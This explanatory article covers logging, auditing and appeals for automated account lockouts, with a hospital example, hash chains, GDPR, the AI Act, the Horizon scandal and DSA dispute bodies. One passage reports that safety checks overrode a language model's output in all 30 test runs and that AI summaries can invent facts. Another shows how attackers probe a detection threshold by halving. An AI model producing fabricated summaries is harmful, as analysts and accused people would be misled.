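The accused students at Dartmouth couldn't defend themselves properly because the medical school didn't give them complete logs. There was nothing to give the sales manager with the USB stick, because the analyst never wrote down her explanation. An organisation that lets software lock people out has to keep enough of a record for an outsider to reconstruct each case, and decide who can read it.

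### A record an outsider could follow

An ordinary security log shows when an account was disabled, but seldom how close the decision was or what anyone did afterwards. The table shows a fuller record for an invented case. On Monday 9 November 2026, a hospital's software disables the account of a nurse who has just signed in on a new ward tablet. Her shift starts at 07:00.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
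| Triggering data | 06:41:10, sign-in from an unknown tablet; 06:41:40 to 06:42:00, 46 patient records opened; copies of both logs attached |
| Rule and model version | Rule "new device and bulk reading", version 3.2; risk model of 12 October |
| Score and threshold | 0.91; the software acts at 0.90 |
| Action | 06:42:05, disable account; succeeded at 06:42:07 |
| Approver | Nobody for this case; the head of security approved the rule on 1 September |
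| Notice to the person | 06:43, text message to her registered phone, with a case number and the help desk's number |
| What the reviewer saw | Both logs and the ward's equipment list; the score only from 07:04 |
| Override | 07:05, analyst 17 decides to release the account |
| Reasons | Nurse reached on her registered number; ward manager confirms the tablet is new; the 46 records are the handover list |
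| Technical result | 07:06, release failed, directory server not responding; 07:31, second attempt succeeded |
| Restoration | 07:34, nurse signs in; alert marked as false; ward manager told; shift paid in full from 07:00 |

The version matters because vendors keep changing their models. Someone who runs the same sign-in through a newer model in March and gets 0.84 might think the software malfunctioned in November. The score and threshold also show that this was a borderline case, which a record saying only "disabled" would not show.

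The hospital should store a copy of what the analyst had on the screen, because a link to a live dashboard will later show different data. The analyst's reasons should be specific enough for someone to check. An entry such as "reviewed, OK" is almost worthless. Software can fill in most of the other fields. If the reasons take two minutes to write, a team that handles 2,000 lockouts a year would spend about 67 hours a year writing them.

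### When an approved action fails

The analyst released the nurse's account at 07:05, but it stayed disabled until 07:31 because a server wasn't responding. If the record had only one field for the outcome, it would have read "disabled" at 07:10, and the nurse might have concluded that the analyst had refused to help her.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for educational networks that records an administrator's decision separately from the firewall's result. Fixed rules rate each alert and select a response. A language model may add advice but can't change the rating or the response. For medium-risk alerts, an administrator approves or rejects the response, and a separate component makes any approved change to the firewall. If the administrator approves a block and the firewall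 returns an error, the approval stays on record and the error gets its own entry.

The system doesn't treat a completed task as proof of a block, because the software can finish its work without creating the firewall rule. If the system crashes halfway through a block, it looks for the rule when it restarts. If it finds the rule, it closes the case without repeating the action. If it can't tell what happened, it puts the case on hold for a person to review.

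The difference between approving a block and the block working could decide a disciplinary case. Suppose the record shows that a manager approved a block on USB transfers at 14:00, and an employee copied a file to a USB stick at 14:20. She appears to have bypassed the block, but if it failed, she may have just plugged in a stick as usual.

The system passed all its tests, including three on administrators' decisions and two on interrupted actions, but Huynh and colleagues ran them with simulated alerts on a single computer. They show that the software worked as designed, but don't measure how it would affect real students. In a separate comparison, the system's safety checks had to intervene in the language model's output in all 30 runs. The system records which parts it replaced. Other security teams that use AI summaries should also record this, or nobody will be able to tell later whether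 an analyst relied on the logs or on something the model made up.

### Making changes visible

Staff who can disable accounts often have wide powers over other systems, possibly including the one that holds the logs, and the logs may reveal their own mistakes. The organisation should therefore send each log entry immediately to a separate system, where the security team can add entries but can't change or delete them. Someone outside the team should administer that system.

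A chain of hashes makes it possible to detect changes that get past these restrictions. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so a change to one entry alters its hash and all the later ones.

A toy version with three entries from the nurse's case shows how this works. It treats each entry's time as a number, so 06:42 becomes 642. The chain starts from zero. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits.

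| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 06:42, account disabled | 0 × 31 + 642 = 642 | 642 |
| 07:05, analyst overrides | 642 × 31 + 705 = 20,607 | 607 |
| 07:31, account restored | 607 × 31 + 731 = 19,548 | 548 |

Suppose the analyst later changes 07:05 to 06:50 to seem quicker. The second fingerprint should now be 552 and the third 843, which don't match the stored 607 and 548. An analyst with enough access could recalculate and replace both, so the hospital also has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the analyst can't reach, such as with an outside auditor. Anyone who compares the auditor's 548 with the new 843 will know that somebody altered the record, though not who did it.

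The toy formula is easy to cheat because many entries give the same three digits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers the full text of the entry. Finding a second text with the same SHA-256 fingerprint is practically impossible.

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the analyst logs a phone call to the nurse that never happened, the chain will still look valid. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as the sales manager's call. The organisation can only find such gaps by comparing the record with an independent source, such as the phone system's list of calls. Someone could also delete the newest entries before the next deposit, and the shortened chain would still look valid. With hourly deposits, up to an hour of entries could be removed this way.

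### What the standards and the AI Act require

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to US federal agencies, and many other organisations use it voluntarily. Control AU-3 requires each audit record to show what type of event occurred, when and where, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. AU-9 requires organisations to protect these records against unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Stricter options include storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection and approval by two people for certain actions. AU-11 requires organisations to retain the records but lets them set the period.

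A hospital could meet AU-3 by recording the sign-in, the lockout and the release. It wouldn't necessarily have to record what the analyst saw or why they released the account, so compliant logs could still be of little use to someone reviewing that decision.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses in employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products.

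The AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other high-risk systems, the logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but they needn't contain everything a person would want for an appeal.

Six months can also be too short. A student in England or Wales normally has twelve months to complain to the OIA after the university's own procedures end. A university that deletes its logs after six months could have none left to show when the complaint arrives.

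### Deleting records, and when to stop deleting

In Europe, the GDPR allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose (data minimisation) and keep it only as long as they need it. The nurse's record should therefore list the 46 patient records by number, without names or diagnoses. SP 800-53 also has an optional control that limits personal information in audit records.

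The hospital could reasonably delete routine sign-in logs after 90 days and keep the records of lockouts for a year or more after it closes the case. An alert and the explanation that cleared it should have the same deletion date. Otherwise the hospital may delete the explanation while it still holds the alert, which would leave the person worse off than if it had deleted both.

Deletion also breaks a hash chain if the deleted details were part of it. The hospital can avoid this by storing personal details separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It should mix a random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise somebody could calculate the fingerprint of every staff number and see which matched. When the hospital deletes the details, it also deletes the random number.

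A legal hold suspends deletion of material that may matter in a dispute. With a 90-day limit, the hospital's software would delete the logs of 9 November on 7 February. If a manager accused the nurse on 15 February of opening patient records without permission, the logs that could clear her would have been deleted eight days earlier. Starting the hold as soon as the security team refers a named person to HR would be safer. The hold should include the vendor's logs, and somebody should be responsible for ending it, or the hospital will end up keeping everything.

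The nurse can also ask the hospital, under Article 18 of the GDPR, to keep data that it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. She can only do this if she knows the record exists, and she would have learned that from the text message at 06:43.

### What the person affected may learn

Different people need different parts of the record. The help desk needs to know the case number and whether the account is working. HR needs the findings and any remaining doubts, but seldom the raw logs. The system should record who opens the file, since colleagues who read it out of curiosity can do harm even if they change nothing.

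The person affected usually has the least access to the record, despite having the best reason to read it. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what organisations must explain about automated decisions under the GDPR in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

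The EU Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data the company used and how. The court said it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

A suitable explanation for the nurse might be: "Someone signed in to your account on a tablet we didn't recognise and opened 46 patient records in 20 seconds. We would have left the account open if the tablet had been on our equipment list." This gives her something to dispute or put right, which "risk score 0.91" doesn't. A 52-minute lockout may be too minor for the GDPR right to apply, but the hospital already has these facts on record and could easily tell her anyway.

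Security teams worry that explanations like this teach attackers how to avoid detection. An intruder who reads the message to the nurse learns to open patient records more slowly. The exact threshold would be more useful, because an intruder who knew the software reacted to 40 records could stop at 39.

Keeping a threshold secret helps less when attackers can easily experiment. Suppose a platform locks any account that downloads more than a certain number of files, somewhere between 1 and 1,024. An attacker who can open new accounts freely could start with 512 files, see whether the account is locked, and keep halving the range. About ten attempts would reveal the limit, even if the platform never explained a lock. At a hospital, each attempt would use up a stolen account and might alert the security team, so the hospital has more reason to keep its threshold secret.

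The hospital can confirm the nurse's identity, then give her the data and the main reasons without the exact threshold. If she needs the threshold to challenge the decision, a court or regulator could examine it in confidence. For trade secrets and other people's data, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly requires the company to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't impose a general ban on access just because disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected Uber's reliance on trade secrecy in 2023.

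A detection threshold isn't necessarily a trade secret. The press release on the judgment doesn't discuss security. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict people's rights for purposes such as detecting crime, and an employer that wants to withhold more on security grounds would need such a law.

### Horizon and the computer that was "always right"

The prosecutions of British subpostmasters show how much harm computer records can do if the accused can't challenge them. Subpostmasters ran local post office branches and had to replace any money missing from their accounts. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls that many of them couldn't explain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

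In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, concluded that software errors could have caused such shortfalls (discussed in Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An entry under a subpostmaster's name therefore didn't prove that the subpostmaster had made it.

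The law of evidence made these errors harder to expose. Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use a document it had produced. Criminal courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

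A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about Horizon's faults. A peer in a later debate, reported by Westminster Brief, asked how people could contest such evidence "without having proper access to the system". Many defendants might have succeeded despite the presumption if the Post Office had disclosed the known errors, but disclosure depends on the accuser's willingness to hand over evidence that weakens its own case.

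The presumption fits security alerts especially badly because it concerns whether the computer worked, and a detector can work as designed and still flag an innocent person. The software that locked out the nurse, for example, had no fault. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in the justice system, argued in its response to the government that prosecutors should acknowledge the errors of probabilistic systems as important evidence for the defence. For a security alert, this would mean telling the defendant how often similar alerts had been wrong.

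Employees and students in civil cases are somewhat better off because no equivalent presumption replaced the old rule for civil courts, as Mayer Brown notes. But a manager at a disciplinary hearing can still make the same assumption informally, as BT's managers did with the security team's report.

### Where reform stands

The UK government asked for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025, with responses due by 15 April. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, then tried to abolish it through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Defendants would also have had a reasonable opportunity to challenge it.

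Almost every modern trial involves computer evidence, so requiring proof that every phone and till is reliable could bring the courts to a standstill. The amendment partly met this objection by admitting unchallenged evidence without such proof. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, also cited a letter from the minister comparing other countries. He pointed out that the criminal courts still function in France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in India, which has a strict statutory process for authenticating it.

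Paul Marshall, a barrister whom the Ministry of Justice invited in 2020 to suggest improvements, made a less drastic proposal. According to Computer Weekly, he recommended that anyone who relies on electronic evidence should automatically provide enough detail to show that they manage their systems professionally. A hospital with records like the nurse's could do this fairly easily, but one that had kept only the alert would struggle, and a court could take that into account.

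Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the minister believing she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, don't change the parts on expert or hearsay evidence. The government's consultation page still showed no outcome in September.

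Subpostmasters are still contesting convictions based on Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that when he first raised those cases, the Post Office said it had no information about the system. He and other campaigners had to work out how it worked with help from people who came forward.

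## Who checks the decisions afterwards, inside and outside the organisation?

A good record is of little use unless somebody with no stake in the decision reads it. In a case review, that person checks whether the hospital was right to lock out a particular nurse. In a system review, they check how often the hospital's software locks out the wrong people, who those people are and how long they wait.

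A case review can restore a locked-out nurse's account, but it does little to prevent the same error from happening to someone else. A system review may show that one lockout in twenty is wrong without identifying most of the people affected. In Michigan, people could contest their own fraud findings, but only a review of all the automated findings showed that most were wrong.

### What appeals leave out

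Appeals can miss most of the mistakes that security software makes. Suppose software disables 1,000 accounts in a year, 50 of them by mistake. Ten people appeal, and reviewers reverse eight of the lockouts. The security team could cite the 1% appeal rate as evidence that the software is nearly always right, while a critic could cite the 80% success rate of appeals as evidence that it is often wrong. Neither figure measures the error rate, which is 5%. The 42 mistakes that the appeals did not reveal remain in the statistics as successful actions.

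A detector that made only eight mistakes could also produce ten appeals and eight reversals, if all eight people wrongly locked out appealed along with two whose lockouts were justified. Its precision would be 99.2%, compared with 95% for the detector that made 50 mistakes.

People have many reasons not to appeal. Someone who regains access to an account by changing a password has little to gain from complaining, and a new employee may not want to draw attention to a security alert. Others don't know they can appeal. A sudden rise in appeals is still worth investigating, because it may be the first sign of a faulty update.

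### Auditing the cases nobody appealed

Many large organisations have an internal audit department, which checks other departments' work and reports to the board. It can check a random sample of all the automated security actions, including those nobody appealed, to estimate how many mistakes went unnoticed.

In the example, the auditors could review 200 of the 990 lockouts that nobody appealed. If they found eight mistakes, or 4%, they could expect about 40 among all 990. Adding the eight mistakes found through appeals would bring the total to about 48. Because the sample is small, the true total could plausibly be from about 30 to 80, but this estimate is still far more informative than the appeals alone. At fifteen minutes a case, the audit would take 50 hours.

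Auditors who only reread the alert will tend to agree with it. They need evidence that the analyst didn't have, such as a conversation with the account holder or a later correction from the vendor. They should also look at every lockout that led to a disciplinary case, but keep those results apart from the random sample, because including them would distort the estimate.

The share of actions reversed means little unless the auditors say how the mistakes were found. They should give separate figures for appeals, analysts' own corrections and the random sample. If the sample repeatedly includes mistakes that nobody appealed, the appeal route probably isn't working.

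Time to reversal should be measured from the lockout, since a person may need days to find out where to complain. A median can hide the worst cases. If nine people get their accounts back in ten minutes and the tenth person waits nine days, the median is ten minutes. The auditors should also report the longest waits and the number of people still locked out.

For actions that need approval, the software can record how long the analyst had the case open. If an analyst approves 260 of 400 lockouts within five seconds of opening each case, nobody should describe those 260 as reviewed.

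An auditor comparing how lockouts affect different groups should calculate the share of each group's members who were wrongly locked out, as well as the share of lockouts that were mistakes. Suppose a company has 9,000 day workers and 1,000 night workers. The software locks out 500 day workers, 20 of them wrongly, and 300 night workers, 12 of them wrongly. In both groups 4% of the lockouts are mistakes, but night workers are more than five times as likely to be wrongly locked out (1.2% of all night workers, against 0.2% of day workers).

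The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated systems' decisions affect workers, and to involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation. Other employers and universities could do the same voluntarily.

### Where an outsider can take a case

Someone who gets nowhere inside the organisation has several outside routes, which differ a good deal in what they can order.

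| Route | Who may use it | What it can order | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (EU, UK) | Anyone whose personal data the organisation handles | Changes to the processing, a ban or a fine; no compensation | News of progress within three months; large cases can take years |
| Employment tribunal (Britain) | For unfair dismissal, employees with enough service | Compensation, occasionally the job back | Months, often more than a year |
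| Student ombudsman (England and Wales) | Students who have finished the university's own procedures | Nothing binding; it recommends remedies such as an apology, compensation or a fresh decision | Usually months |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim | Binding orders and compensation | Days for an urgent order, years for a full case with appeals |
| Out-of-court body under the Digital Services Act | EU users of online platforms | Nothing binding | 90 days, or up to 180 for complex disputes |

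Only an urgent court order is likely to arrive before an exam or the end of a pay period, and few students or couriers can pay for one. The other routes for review mainly deal with the consequences of the decision.

A data protection authority is the best placed of these to review a whole system, because it can demand documents and order an organisation to change its practice for everyone. It may take a long time, as with the Uber fine, which came about six years after the first French complaint. An employment tribunal examines how the employer treated one person, so it can award that person compensation and leave the detector that flagged them running unchanged.

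Access also depends on a person's status. An employee in Britain usually needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, or six months from 1 January 2027. A self-employed courier can't bring that claim.

### Suspended accounts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most developed scheme for people who lose an online account. It covers online platforms, meaning services that publish users' material, and exempts most small companies from its complaint rules. It generally doesn't cover an employer's email system or a university's learning site. But a social media suspension can also cost a self-employed person an entire business, as Walsroder Zeitung's *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert* (2026) points out.

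A user whose account a platform suspends for breaking its rules has three protections:

1. The platform must give reasons, including the facts, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how to contest the decision.
2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone.
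3. The user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but doesn't have to follow the decision.

The user can also go to court at any stage.

Internal complaints are by far the most common form of review. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or nearly 50 million, mostly without involving anyone outside the company. The 30% covers decisions about both posts and accounts. Like the 80% in the earlier example, it is also hard to interpret, because a high reversal rate can mean that the software is bad, that the reviewers are fair or that people complain only when they have a strong case.

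*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified dispute bodies, none of which currently charges users. The platform pays for each dispute, whether it wins or loses.

### How the suspension cases ended

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on suspensions. The centre, which Ireland certified, began taking disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, of which over 5,000 were within its scope. It was able to examine the disputed material in fewer than 150 of the in-scope requests, or under 3%, and disagreed with the platform in about 35% of those it examined.

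In nearly all the other cases, the platform didn't supply the post that had supposedly led to the suspension. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. This is a procedural ruling, made without considering whether the suspension was right.

Any quoted success rate should distinguish defaults from cases the centre reviewed. Across disputes of every type, the centre made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, including 7,378 defaults. Users won 88% of the time if defaults count as wins, but they won 59% of the reviewed cases and only 35% of the reviewed suspension cases.

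The 35% doesn't show how many suspensions were wrong either. The platforms determined which cases the centre could examine, and they may have found it easier to send material that clearly broke their rules.

Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a German dispute body that employs some of them, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. In disputes about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to send that content, it based 66% of its decisions on the fact that information was missing.

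Users who win a dispute don't necessarily get their accounts back. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. At TikTok, 69% of complainants got what they had asked for, compared with fewer than 7% at Meta. These figures cover disputes about posts as well as accounts.

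### Do the platforms comply?

Platforms' cooperation varies widely, and Meta's record on suspensions is poor. Appeals Centre Europe had more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but received the material for fewer than 100 of them. It says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile.

In their defence, platforms have told the dispute bodies that they are unsure whether data protection law lets them share related content, such as the thread around a comment. Sullivan and colleagues, who run a working group of platforms, also object to the fees. The Commission's original proposal drew on an experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which complainants paid a fee and got it back if they won. Competition between the bodies has since driven user fees to zero, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system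 now rewards the number of cases over their quality. A small refundable fee might discourage weak complaints, but it wouldn't help a dispute body that has nothing to examine.

Regulators have so far concentrated on the platforms' own complaint systems. In October 2025 the European Commission criticised Meta's system in preliminary findings, partly because users couldn't attach documents to prove their case. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*).

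That would have helped someone like Mark, the father with the doctor's request, if his dispute had been with Meta. But Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, quoted by Ströbele Romero, wants to know who will examine the files and how much of that work Meta will automate. Dimitratou also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission has no other proceedings open on Meta's moderation or complaint routes.

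The Commission has also published an outside study of the dispute bodies. *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* concludes that the scheme is working and developing but depends on better cooperation. It expressly excludes the question of whether the largest platforms comply.

Users can also complain to a national regulator. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur received 3,321 submissions in 2025, of which 2,033 concerned possible breaches of the DSA, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. Most complaints were about inadequate reasons for restrictions or hard-to-use reporting systems, and the regulator forwards most of them to Ireland, where many of the largest platforms are based (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

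### The gap for security lockouts

The DSA's complaint rules may not apply when a platform suspends an account for security reasons. They apply when a platform acts because of information that the user provided, such as a post or a profile picture. In ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the dispute bodies accept that some restrictions fall outside their remit, such as those imposed for trying to take over other people's accounts, spreading malware or signing in from blocked devices.

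ODS Network says platforms have stretched this exception to keep out thousands of cases, calling the reason "behaviour" even when the behaviour was posting something. It wants platforms to provide evidence in each case that only technical signals triggered the action. That seems fair, since the user can't see the signals and so can't disprove the claim.

People whose accounts are hijacked may get no remedy from these bodies. If the platform acted on a suspicious sign-in, there may be no dispute that the bodies can hear. If it acted because the intruder posted scams, a reviewer who looked only at the posts would correctly find that they broke the rules, so the reviewer would also need to ask who wrote them. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take cases about hacked accounts, and Eder and colleagues report that the Hungarian body has rejected cases about suspensions that followed hacking.

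Short lockouts are also hard to review because some platforms refuse to discuss a restriction once it has expired. ODS Network describes a platform that removed a post about an election candidate on 26 November and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. The platform then said there was nothing left to dispute. The dispute bodies rightly reject this reasoning, which would deny any review to a courier who lost one weekend of work or a student who missed one exam.

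### From single disputes to the whole platform

Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its suspensions often hit queer and progressive accounts. Complaints alone can't settle whether the critics are right, since some groups may be better organised at complaining than others. Someone, such as an internal auditor, would have to compare error rates between groups in a random sample of suspensions.

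Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that decisions on individual disputes can reveal patterns. The centre has passed its findings on hate speech to regulators. But it has reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions, which is too few to show much.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits examine whether a platform meets its legal duties. The consultancy KPMG lists terms and conditions, reporting systems and transparency reports among the recurring problems. An auditor can check that a complaint system exists and is supervised by staff, but not measure how many suspensions were mistakes.

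### Who audits the vendor?

Employers and universities usually don't own the model that locks an account. They can audit their own analysts, but they normally can't inspect the vendor's model or the data behind a risk score.

No outside body routinely checks these decisions. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer must allow audits, but these cover how it handles the data. The independent laboratories don't measure wrongful lockouts. Even once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, suppliers of systems for employment and education will generally assess their own compliance.

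Vendors often offer a certificate instead, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside certifier checks whether the vendor assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, monitors its systems and corrects problems. The certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

Certification has some value, because a certified vendor should be able to say who is responsible for a faulty detector and how it handles complaints. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy, and the certifier doesn't count wrongful lockouts. A vendor could hold a certificate and still sell a detector that is wrong one time in five, provided it had followed its own process for assessing and accepting that risk. The certificate also covers only the activities it names, so a customer should check that these include the product that locks accounts, not just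 the vendor's chatbot.

The customer can ask for more useful information in the contract: precision for each type of action, the number of actions each figure is based on, an explanation of how the vendor decides that an action was wrong, and prompt notice when the vendor withdraws an alert. The customer can then compare the vendor's figures with its own audits.

A small customer has too few lockouts to estimate the error rate precisely on its own. If auditors examine *n* randomly chosen lockouts and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. A company that has twenty lockouts a year and finds no mistakes in them could therefore say only that the rate is probably below 15%. To support a claim of 99% precision, it would need 300 lockouts without a mistake, which would take fifteen years.

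Fifteen such companies could collect the same number in a year by pooling their audits. Administrators did something similar informally when they compared notes during the Entra lockouts. The pooled figures would need careful reading, because one fault at the vendor could affect all fifteen at once, and a year without such a fault may only mean they were lucky.
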